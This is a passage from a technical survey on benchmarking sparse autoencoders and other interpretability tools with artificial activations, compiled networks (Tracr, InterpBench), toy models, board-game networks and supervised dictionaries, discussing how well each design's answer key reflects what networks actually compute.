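
$$(e_j - e_m)\cdot a \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } m \ne j$$

Doubling the activation doubles the left side, so the same latent is still selected. The region is a pyramid with its tip at the origin, and for larger $k$ it is a union of such pyramids. TopK can therefore separate concepts that lie at different angles, but not concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin. It also uses $k$ latents on every input, which suits the data only if all concepts need the same number of latents.

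Locatello and colleagues proved that a disentanglement method's built-in assumptions have to match the data, and this argument applies the same point to SAEs. But it covers only single latents, and several ReLU latents together can mark off a region that none of them could alone.

### Near clusters and wide clusters

To test separability, Hindupur and colleagues placed six round clusters in a plane, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The near clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the far ones, so a straight line can separate a far cluster from the other five, but not a near one.

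Some latents in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had an F1 of 1 for a far cluster, but none exceeded 0.5 for a near one. A latent that fires on three whole clusters, including the near one, gets 0.5. Geometry alone would allow about 0.67, because a line can cut off a near cluster together with just one far cluster, so training probably caused some of the shortfall.

TopK did rather poorly on both near and far clusters, although it should have done well because the clusters are easy to tell apart by angle. The test put TopK at a disadvantage because Hindupur and colleagues never set $k$ below 4, even though two numbers are enough to describe any point in a plane.

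The near clusters are also unusually hard to isolate in two dimensions. Suppose that only one concept is present at a time and that directions overlap by at most 0.1, as in the Linear Representation Bench. A latent pointing along a concept of strength 1 would have a value of 1 when that concept is present and at most 0.3 when a concept of strength 3 is present, so a simple threshold would separate them. The threshold would fail only if the other concepts were at least ten times as strong.

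The test of dimensionality used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with the same total variance spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of that cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and kept the error below 20% on nearly all of them. This agrees with the derivation, but Hindupur and colleagues didn't test BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed $k$ than against competition between latents.

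### An SAE built for these data

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, to handle both problems. Each latent has a prototype $p_j$, a point in activation space, and its reading depends on the distance from that point to the activation:

$$z = \text{sparsemax}(v), \qquad v_j = -\lambda\,\lVert a - p_j\rVert^2$$

Sparsemax replaces the readings with the nearest list of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. If three prototypes lie at squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 3, and $\lambda$ is 1, the latents are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Each latent fires only in the area around its prototype, so it can isolate a near cluster. The number of active latents can also vary.

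SpaDE had latents with an F1 of 1 for both near and far clusters. On the clusters of different widths, its number of active latents matched the number of dimensions almost exactly at one setting. These results are circular as evidence for SpaDE, because Hindupur and colleagues picked two properties, designed an SAE around them, and tested it on data that have them. The clusters are also well separated by distance, which SpaDE's encoder measures. The data therefore fit SpaDE's assumptions but not those of a ReLU SAE.

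Two further tests used activations from trained models instead of activations arranged by hand. In the first, Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer language model on sentences from an artificial grammar and treated parts of speech as the concepts. In the second, they used DINOv2, an image model, and treated ten classes of photograph as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents had a perfect F1 for the parts of speech and for several of the photograph classes, including tench and French horn, and no other SAE did as well. SpaDE's result in the grammar test is more convincing because it kept its settings from the cluster data, while the other SAEs' scores were their best over many settings.

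These tests remove the hand-made geometry, but the concepts in all four experiments are still mutually exclusive, since a word in the grammar has one part of speech and a photograph belongs to one class. Hindupur and colleagues list this as a limitation. DINOv2 may also suit SpaDE unusually well. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) explains that DINOv2's training compares its outputs with 128,000 prototypes, which encourages it to represent images as mixtures of landmarks.

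Three later studies tried SpaDE where concepts can occur together. All three share authors with the original team, and SpaDE didn't come first in any of them:

- Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2b. They measured how closely the best latent for each label tracked it. TopK did well, as did an SAE trained on differences between pairs of activations, and both generally beat SpaDE.
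- Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for illegal moves in the activations of a network trained on the board game Othello. Their detector ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time on raw activations. The best of eight SAE designs, a Gated SAE, raised this to about 75%.
- Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while every SAE of the five standard designs explained at least 84%.

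Bhalla and colleagues also offer a reason why prototypes struggle with overlapping concepts. Suppose an activation is the sum of a weekday vector and a month vector. A prototype near these activations represents a combination, such as a Monday in March, so covering the data takes 84 prototypes, although there are only 19 weekdays and months. They prove that if the weekday and month vectors lie in perpendicular subspaces and every month vector is at least $\delta$ long, then any prototype within $\varepsilon$ of the data is at least $\delta - \varepsilon$ away from every pure weekday vector.

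The proof applies only to prototypes near the data. Prototypes elsewhere can separate the parts, because the sum of the weekday and month vectors is also the average of twice the weekday vector and twice the month vector. Hindupur and colleagues prove that weights adding up to 1 can represent sparse sums of directions, once the data are rescaled. However, SpaDE's training penalty pulls active prototypes toward the data, where they can't separate the parts.

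### Circles, spokes and corners

Breaking the linear assumption in test data is better justified if real networks break it too. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A location with independent latitude and longitude would be reducible, but points spread around a circle are irreducible because their coordinates always satisfy $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, however the axes are turned.

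By this definition, Hindupur and colleagues' 126-dimensional cluster isn't a single feature, because it follows a spherical Gaussian distribution, which splits into 126 independent one-dimensional parts.

Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups produced circles with the days of the week, the months or the years of the twentieth century in order. To check whether larger models use such circles, they then asked questions like which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly.

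They next changed the day's position on the circle in an early layer and set the rest of that activation to its average. The answers shifted almost as much as when they replaced the whole activation, which is good evidence that the model computes with the circle. GPT-2 also has circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a circle isn't enough to show that a model computes with it.

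Whether the positions between days mean anything is less clear. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation toward Sunday and "very late" moved it toward Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined these positions in Llama-3.1-8B and found little sign that the model uses them:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Clock time in the sentence | Moves the day by at most 6.3 degrees, with neighboring days 44 to 60 degrees apart |
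| Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" | Move it by a similar amount |
| Pushing the activation halfway to the next day | Changes the hour the model predicts by about a minute |
| An equal push along a direction linked to time of day | Changes the predicted hour by one to two hours |
| Doubt about which of two days is meant | Moves the activation inward toward the center, not into the gap between days |

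When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the ring of weekdays in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They point out that weekdays are a case where separate states would be expected, and they didn't test continuous quantities such as color.

Ordinary one-dimensional features could also produce a circle. In the "synthetic months" data of *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), each month is a feature that is either on or off, with a probability that depends on a position along a curve. Small autoencoders trained to compress such features arrange them in patterns that reflect their correlations. Other curves give figure-of-eight and spherical correlations. A circle in a language model may therefore reflect which words occur together,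 without being the basic unit that the model stores.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes yet another shape, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It describes an activation as a sum of weighted averages, each taken over its own set of fixed points, called archetypes:

$$a = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{hj}\, A_{hj}, \qquad \alpha_{hj}\ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{hj} = 1 \text{ for each } h$$

One set might contain archetypes for animals and another for textures, so that an image patch is a mix of dog and wolf plus a mix of fur and grass. The argument for this shape comes from attention, which combines information from different positions. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the network adds these outputs together. But the averaged vectors change with every input, so attention alone doesn't explain why the archetypes should stay fixed.

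If the hypothesis is right, pushing an activation along a concept's direction strengthens the concept only until the activation reaches the archetype. Beyond that, the activation leaves the region that the network normally uses.

### What it means to recover a surface

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, meaning smooth curves or surfaces of low dimension. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

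Matching directions no longer makes sense as a measure of recovery. For example, four latents that point both ways along two perpendicular axes can reconstruct every point on a circle in the plane of those axes, and so can eight latents spaced 45 degrees apart. If an answer key listed two axes of the plane as the features, the best match among the eight latents would be at least 0.92 for each axis, whichever axes the key used. The best match among the four latents could be anywhere from 0.71 to 1, depending on that arbitrary choice.

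Bhalla and colleagues instead say that an SAE captures a manifold if one small group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a set error. The group can be no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which is two for a circle. They describe failure through shattering, where separate latents cover separate stretches of the manifold, and through dilution, where many redundant latents overlap and no small group is enough.

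Under their theorem, accurate reconstruction of a manifold in $k$ dimensions implies capture if two conditions hold. The decoder must contain $k$ directions that span the manifold's space, and every two decoder directions must overlap by less than $1/(2k-1)$, which is one third for a circle. The theorem assumes that training has already found a suitable group, which is much of the difficulty. It also assumes an idealized encoder that allows negative latents. Real SAE latents can't be negative, so two of them can't reconstruct a whole circle centered on zero. By a rough calculation, they can explain at most 75% of its variance.

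To test the theory, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was a sum of random points from four of these manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and measured how much of each manifold its best few latents could reconstruct.

This score peaked near $k = 4$, and higher values of $k$ led to dilution. The peak is odd because four shapes occupy about ten dimensions on average, too many for four active latents to capture fully. Bhalla and colleagues also estimated which latents tend to fire together or exclude each other after accounting for all the other latents. With this measure, the groups for different shapes were clearest with $k$ between about 8 and 16, which fits the theory better.

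The benchmark is also easier than the case it represents. The paper's definition of superposition requires manifolds that together occupy more dimensions than the space has. The 48 shapes occupy only 126 of the 128 dimensions, so a linear calculation could in principle separate them perfectly.

Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that varied one quantity at a time, such as a temperature, a year or a color. None of the SAE designs they analyzed compactly captured the manifolds that represent these quantities. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupied. When the prompts varied the year, some latents fired on years with the same final digit, while others carried information about the decade. The requirement that latents be nonnegative explains only a small part of the excess, because one extra latent per manifold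 can be enough to satisfy that constraint.

They also found that grouping latents by decoder direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the latents for colors, days and temperatures. Grouping them by which ones fire together worked much better. This may be one reason Engels and colleagues found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features.

### A mismatched benchmark has its own theory

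Defenders of the linear account can reply that curved or clustered data are no more neutral than sums of directions. Each generator implies its own definition of success:

| Account | What an activation is | What an SAE should find |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representation hypothesis | A sum of scaled directions | One latent per direction |
| Hindupur and colleagues' clusters | A point in one of several groups | Latents that fire on only one group |
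| Bhalla and colleagues' manifolds | A sum of points on curves or surfaces | A small group of latents per manifold |
| Minkowski hypothesis | A sum of weighted averages | The archetypes |

The same SAE can succeed under one definition and fail under another. Seven latents that each fire on one day of the week would be an ideal result on clustered data, but Bhalla and colleagues would call it shattering. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the days are seven separate states, then seven separate latents are the correct result.

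Changing one assumption at a time answers part of this objection, because each comparison shows an assumption that a method depends on, even if people disagree about which dataset is realistic. Hindupur and colleagues' near and far clusters differ only in their distance from the origin, so the drop in ReLU's F1 from 1 to 0.5 has a clear cause, even if real activations look nothing like six clusters in a plane. Korznikov and colleagues compared two settings with the same average number of active features, and TopK's recovery was near-perfect only when all features fired equally often. When Mueller and colleagues increased the correlation between two concepts in steps, SpaDE's scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5, whereas those of the SAE trained on pairs held steady up to 1, as its theory predicts.

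Breaking one assumption at a time can miss failures that only combinations cause. A method might work on data with uneven firing rates and on data with curved features, but fail on data with both. If each of ten assumptions can either hold or be broken, testing them one at a time takes 11 datasets, including the unmodified one, while testing every combination takes 1,024.

It also doesn't show which assumptions real networks break, or by how much. Researchers have to measure that in real models, as Gupta and colleagues did for weekdays in ordinary web text. After they removed shifts common to all seven days, the activations for a single day had a spread of 0.23 times the ring's radius, while neighboring days were about 0.9 radii apart. A generator could start with seven tight clusters and gradually widen them into a continuous ring. If the ranking of SAE designs changed only at spreads far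 above 0.23, the dispute between spokes and rings wouldn't matter for choosing an SAE to study weekdays.

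## Networks whose computations are known or partly known

A generator that widens seven clusters into a ring can show how an SAE handles each shape. But no later layer processes the artificial activations, so the test can't show whether a network uses the features. Some researchers therefore test interpretability tools on whole networks and try to ensure that they know what the network computes, which requires more than controlling the training data.

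### Known data, unknown network

Suppose a dataset on ice cream sales gives each day's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and its makers calculated the sales from the Celsius column. A network can predict the sales perfectly from either column or from a mixture of the two. If it learns to use Fahrenheit, an interpretability tool that correctly reports this will be marked wrong by an answer key based on how the sales were calculated, because that key doesn't describe how the network predicts them.

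Concept bottleneck models are a real example. They first predict a list of concepts from an input, then predict a label from those concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of robots with features such as pointed feet or knees, and sorted them into two types by a known rule. When they trained a standard model on the concepts in that rule, replacing its concept predictions with the true values raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. When another AI model had supplied the concept labels for training, the same correction lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

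Errors in those labels might have explained the drop, so Skirzyński and colleagues also rounded each model's own concept predictions to yes or no. Rounding left every yes-or-no prediction the same, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. Although a known rule determined every label, the models had been relying partly on extra information in the exact probabilities, such as the difference between 0.6 and 0.9.

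*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a network's output. (A "feature" here is an input, such as a pixel or a table column, not a direction in activation space.) Many different models can fit the same data equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that an answer key derived from synthetic data is trustworthy only when the data come with a handcrafted network known to follow the same rule as the data.

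They built such networks for several simple behaviors and trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. In one test, some inputs cancel the effect of others. The errors below are averages over five runs, and lower is better:

| Attribution method | Handcrafted network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
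| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Shapley value sampling was clearly best on the handcrafted network, but DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients matched it on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how one input cancels another in the handcrafted network. The cancellation pushes a hidden unit to zero, where the gradient is also zero, so gradient-based methods give no credit to either input. A trained network probably spreads the cancellation over many units. The correct attributions are more certain in a handcrafted network, but quirks of its design can change how the methods rank.

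Handcrafted networks are better suited to finding definite mistakes. One of them has inputs that can't affect its prediction, so any credit a method gives those inputs is an error. DeepLIFT's error on this network averaged 62.9, which led Lee and colleagues to find a fault in a popular software library's version of the method. Correcting the fault reduced the error to zero. On trained networks the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so the fault would probably have gone unnoticed in a benchmark without the handcrafted network.

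### Taking the answer key from the network

Another option is to train a network normally and then measure what it uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction, and build their answer key from the second kind. They remove one part of an input and record how much the network's output $f$ changes:

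$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j)$$

For example, they erase the beak from a silhouette of a bird. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the network isn't reacting to an unfamiliar kind of picture. The key describes the network even if it is often wrong, which matters because one of their models had an F1 of only 0.63.

The key still depends on what counts as removing something. For data in tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower one input by a single step of 0.01. The answer key is then

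$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

which is almost exactly what the simplest attribution method, Gradient, calculates. Gradient duly scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the key, while the next-best method scored 0.78. On the bird silhouettes, where the intervention removes a whole part, Gradient was no better than chance at picking out the relevant pixels.

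Gradient's near-perfect score is therefore circular, since the method and the key perform nearly the same calculation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues read their results as evidence that different methods suit different kinds of data. That may be true, but they also changed the definition of importance between the two tests, so the comparison can't show which change explains the results.

### Compiling a program into weights

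*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because the weights come from the program rather than from training, researchers know what the network computes. A transformer's layers read from and add to a shared channel called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and the MLP layers between them process each position separately.

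The programs are in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond roughly to these two kinds of layer. One example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations and how they depend on each other.
2. It works out which values each operation could produce.
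3. It translates each operation into a ready-made attention or MLP block.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each result is available when a later block needs it.
5. It gives every variable its own part of the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

In the compiled letter-counting network, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and an attention layer averages those marks. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for their average, so the researchers know what every number in it means.

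This certainty makes the network very unlike a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, it has no superposition, and anyone can read its variables directly from the axes. An interpretability tool might succeed only because of this simple structure. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled models a minimum bar, though they add that some tools might rely on properties of real networks that compiled ones lack.

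They also tried to make the networks more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the original weights and trained one matrix that compresses everything written to the stream and expands everything read from it. The training penalized wrong answers and any departure from the original network's output at each layer. The letter-counting network needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14. The compression dropped unnecessary inputs, such as the one that marks an "a", and stored some of the others in overlapping directions.

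After compression, a network that sorts numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original stored each number's target position by giving every possible position its own dimension, whereas the compressed network seems to have used one dimension and varied the size of the value. The representation changed even though training could alter only one matrix and explicitly discouraged different internals. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the compiler's labels no longer exactly described the network's internals.

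### Training a network to follow a program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train all of a network's weights but force the network to follow a chosen structure. They assign each step of a program to a component of the network (an attention head or an MLP) and call the set of assigned components the circuit. The training relies on interchange interventions, in which they run the network on one input but replace one component's output with its output on another input.

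In the letter-counting program, the input "aaxa" gives a final answer of 1/4. Replacing the output of the component that marks each "x" with its output for "xxaa" should change the answer to 2/4, because the rest of the program now receives two marks. An existing training method rewards a network for changing its answers in this way, but leaves the components outside the circuit unchanged. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues found that these components often affected the answer too. Their stricter version also swaps the outputs of these components and penalizes any change in the answer.

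Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 follow programs compiled by Tracr, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit proposed for GPT-2. The team trained the 16 main networks until they responded correctly to every tested swap, inside and outside the circuit.

They then tested five tools for finding circuits on these 16 networks. ACDC, which removes connections and checks whether the output changes, outperformed Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time, and the difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, hadn't shown which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC.

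The way Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues made the networks may have influenced this ranking. They found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had been trained until they performed perfectly. This may have hurt Subnetwork Probing, which relies on gradients. ACDC may have benefited because it works by intervening on the network, and the team also used interventions to train the networks. But integrated gradients did well too, so the benchmark doesn't simply favor methods that intervene.

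Two tests checked how realistic these networks are. In the first, the distribution of weights in one of them was much closer to that of a normally trained network than to that of a Tracr network. In the second, the team used ACDC to choose which components to remove and measured how accurate the networks remained. The results were closer to those of normally trained networks than Tracr's were. The second test is useful evidence about how the networks behave when ACDC is applied to them, but it is weaker evidence about the networks in general because ACDC is also one of the tools being tested.

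The circuits used as the answer key are also open to doubt. When the team replaced a component's output with its average, only components in the circuit mattered. When they replaced it with zero, some components outside the circuit also mattered. They say this may mean that the circuits aren't entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider setting outputs to zero unreliable. Training makes the outside components irrelevant for inputs and swaps like those it used, but these components may still contribute a constant that the rest of the network needs.

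A bigger limitation for SAEs is that each network in the benchmark performs a single small task, with too few features to require superposition, so Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues didn't test SAEs. The answer key also lists which component computes a variable, but not which direction represents it.

The InterpBench paper describes its benchmark as a worst-case test, because a tool that can't find circuits in these networks won't give faithful results in large language models. This argument assumes that the benchmark is no harder than a real model, and the small gradients are a reason to doubt that.

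### A toy model with a disputed answer key

Many researchers skip these safeguards and train a small network on a task they understand, then treat the task as a description of the network. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues did something like this to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. One of their test networks had to compute 100 functions, one for each input:

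$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,100$$

A direct connection carries the $x_i$ part from input to output, so the network's 50 neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLUs. Each input is usually zero, and otherwise uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The obvious strategy is to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. Ignoring a ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so ignoring half of them gives an average of 1/12, or about 0.083, over all 100 functions.

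The trained network reached about 0.06, and its weights treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. This would be computation in superposition, in which a network uses sparsity to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues suggested, however, that what they called compressed computation might be subtly different.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traces the advantage to an accident of the set-up. Braun and colleagues had passed the inputs through a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, giving each one a random direction. Random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.03, so the direct connection returned each input with small amounts of the other 99 mixed in. The neurons had to correct for this, and their real task was

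$$\text{target} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the correction for the mixing.

A simplified example without ReLUs shows how an extra task can make the problem easier. Suppose one unit has to copy two inputs to two outputs. It can carry only one direction, so it loses the other, for a squared error of 1. Now suppose the targets are $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $x_2 + 0.5x_1$. When the inputs are equal, each target is 1.5 times its input, and when they are opposite, each target is 0.5 times its input. The mixing makes the first direction more important and the second less so, and the unit can carry the first and ignore the second, which reduces the error to 0.25.

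Several experiments support this explanation:

- With $M$ removed, the trained network no longer beat the obvious strategy.
- For small amounts of mixing, the error fell almost in proportion to the size of $M$.
- A random symmetric matrix in place of the original $M$ gave nearly the same error.
- The directions that the neurons used lay mostly among the 50 that $M$ made most important.

Braun and colleagues had suggested that the residual stream only helped with training. To test this, the follow-up study trained a network with the mixing and then continued training it without the mixing. The error immediately rose to at least the obvious strategy's level. If the network had learned to compute 100 ReLUs and needed the mixing only to get started, it should have kept its advantage after the mixing was removed.

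The study didn't work out the whole mechanism, which is why its title includes "probably". Weights built by hand from $M$ also beat the obvious strategy, but by less than the trained network did. The evidence against the original reading is still strong, because removing one ingredient removed the whole effect.

*Compressed Computation* (2025), a separate study of small networks that compute logical ANDs, suggests that the problem is more general. It notes that earlier toy models used a hidden layer narrower than the input, which makes it hard to tell computation in superposition from compressed computation. A low error on a known task doesn't show which of the two a network is doing.

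The dispute also affects the test of Braun and colleagues' method. They counted it as a success that the method separated the network's computations into one mechanism for each input function. If the network's solution is organized around the 50 directions favored by $M$, 100 separate mechanisms may describe the task better than they describe the network. The method's result would then match the expected answer because both reflect how the researchers divided up the problem.

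### Board games

Testing SAEs requires a network with many features, ideally one that nobody has forced into a particular structure. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two networks that other researchers had trained to predict the next move in a game. One was trained on 20 million random games of Othello and the other on 16 million human games of chess. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board positions.

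These networks probably keep track of the board anyway. Their moves are nearly always legal (99.8% of the time in chess), and simple linear classifiers can read the position from their activations. Researchers have also changed a network's next move by editing its internal representation of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used facts about the position as an answer key. For chess, they used 768 facts about which piece is on which square (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), such as "there is a white knight on f3". They also used strategic facts chosen from their own knowledge of chess, such as whether a piece is pinned.

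They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. The first, coverage, finds the latent that best detects each fact and averages the F1 scores over the set of facts $G$:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\,\max_{j,\,t}\;F_1\big(\text{latent } j \text{ above threshold } t,\; g\big)$$

The second, board reconstruction, uses 1,000 games to find latents that are at least 95% precise for some fact. It then predicts the board in another 1,000 games by counting a fact as true whenever one of its precise latents fires.

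The two scores can conflict. Suppose one latent fires when a white knight is on f3 early in the game, and another fires when it's there late in the game. Each has perfect precision but fires in only half the cases, so the best F1 is 0.67. Together they identify the knight every time, so reconstruction is perfect. Which score is right depends on whether the network has one feature for the knight or two, which can't be determined from the rules of chess.

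Karvonen and colleagues admit that both scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. Othello is a good example. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the Othello network represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white. The current player changes almost every move, so a latent for "my disc on d3" would be right only about half the time as a detector of black discs. An SAE that had found exactly what the network uses would therefore fail a test that labels discs by color.

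The benchmark helped compare training methods. Karvonen and colleagues introduced p-annealing, which starts with the usual L1 penalty and gradually shifts it toward a count of the active latents. On both the new scores and the older proxies, it improved on standard training and matched Gated SAEs, which need more computation. But the results in another 2024 report, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Only 9/180 Board State Features in OthelloGPT*, were much less encouraging.

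Some of the same researchers later built SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs on ordinary language models. Cao and colleagues argue that knowing how a network represents the board is little evidence of whether it has learned how the game changes from move to move. They cite an Othello network, trained on championship games, that can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. The network that Karvonen and colleagues used, trained on random games, doesn't have this fault.

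Cao and colleagues also found that linear classifiers trained on that network's activations can distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal move. A list of which discs are where doesn't contain this information, so an SAE latent that responds to an illegal move would match nothing on the list and look like a failure, even if the network uses the information.

### Supervised dictionaries in a language model

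Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda applied the same approach to a real language model, GPT-2, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). They gave it sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

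They then built a dictionary from these labels. In its simplest form, the direction for "the repeated name is John" is the average activation over all sentences where that's true, minus the overall average. An activation is approximately the sum of the relevant directions:

$$a \approx \bar a + u_{\text{repeated}}(\text{John}) + u_{\text{other}}(\text{Mary}) + u_{\text{order}}(\text{Mary first})$$

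Averages like these were a weak ground truth for Tang and colleagues' photographs, because photographs of the same subject also had other things in common. Here the researchers wrote the sentences, so they could vary each attribute independently and the others would cancel out in the average.

They also found that GPT-2 still performed the task when they replaced its activations with the dictionary's approximations, and that swapping one direction for another changed its answers as expected. SAEs learned interpretable features for the task too, but editing them gave less control over the model than editing with the dictionary. The SAEs could fail by missing an attribute when another in the same activation was only slightly stronger, or by splitting an attribute with only two values, such as the order of the names, into many latents.

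These checks support the key by showing that its directions are sufficient for the task, but they don't show that it is unique. The same sentences can also be described by the first name, the second name and which of them is repeated, and averaging over those attributes would give a different dictionary. Researchers can compare how well the two dictionaries control the model, but only if they think of both. Later tests that label sentences by researchers' own categories, including Mueller and colleagues' work on voice and tense, have the same limitation.

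### Certainty and realism

These designs can be compared by how certain their answer keys are and how closely their networks resemble ordinary language models:

| Design | Certainty of the answer key | Resemblance to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations | Complete | Low, with no network to use the features |
| Tracr | Complete, unless the network is compressed | Low, with mostly zero weights and no superposition |
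| InterpBench | High, for the kinds of swap used in training | Fairly low, with learned weights but one small task each |
| Toy networks trained on a known task | Low until someone studies the mechanism | Low |
| Board-game networks | Moderate, since the key is incomplete and depends on its wording | Moderate, with normal training but narrow data |
| Supervised dictionaries | Moderate, with causal checks on one task | High, but only for one kind of sentence |

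The more realistic a benchmark network is, the less certain researchers usually are about what it computes. The compressed-computation network was not very realistic, but there was still little certainty about its computation. When a network is small and its task is simple, researchers can be too confident that they know how it works.

A test of SAEs needs a network that uses a large number of known features and stores them in superposition. None of these designs meets all of these requirements. Artificial activations contain many known features in superposition, but no network uses them. The networks in Tracr and InterpBench use known variables, but too few. A compressed Tracr network comes closest in principle, provided that researchers check whether compression has changed how the network represents each variable.

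For now, board-game networks are probably the best compromise for testing SAEs, because they learned hundreds of checkable features without anyone specifying how to store them. A high coverage score on these networks is evidence that an SAE can find features in a normally trained network. Scores on artificial activations can't provide that evidence. A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may represent the missing facts in another form.

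## Do findings from artificial data hold in real language models?

Researchers know at least some of the true features of board-game networks, but not those of ordinary language models, so they can't repeat a recovery test on language models. They can still check whether a finding from a toy model (a small artificial dataset built to show one effect) carries over, if the toy model yields a prediction that is specific and can be tested without knowing the true features. Rival explanations shouldn't lead to the same prediction, and researchers should fix it before they look at the language model.

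Predicting that SAEs will make mistakes is useless, because every account implies it. A more specific prediction, such as that adding a latent for poodles will remove a trace of poodle from the dog latent, is much better. Predictions also provide stronger evidence when they are made before the result is known, because a researcher who already knows the result can adjust a toy model's settings until it appears. A toy model built after the result is known can still gain support by predicting something new.

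### The word "short"

Feature absorption was first observed during a search for latents in Gemma-2-2b that detect a word's first letter. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports that one latent seemed to fire on words starting with S and had an F1 of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", a word the model can spell. A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

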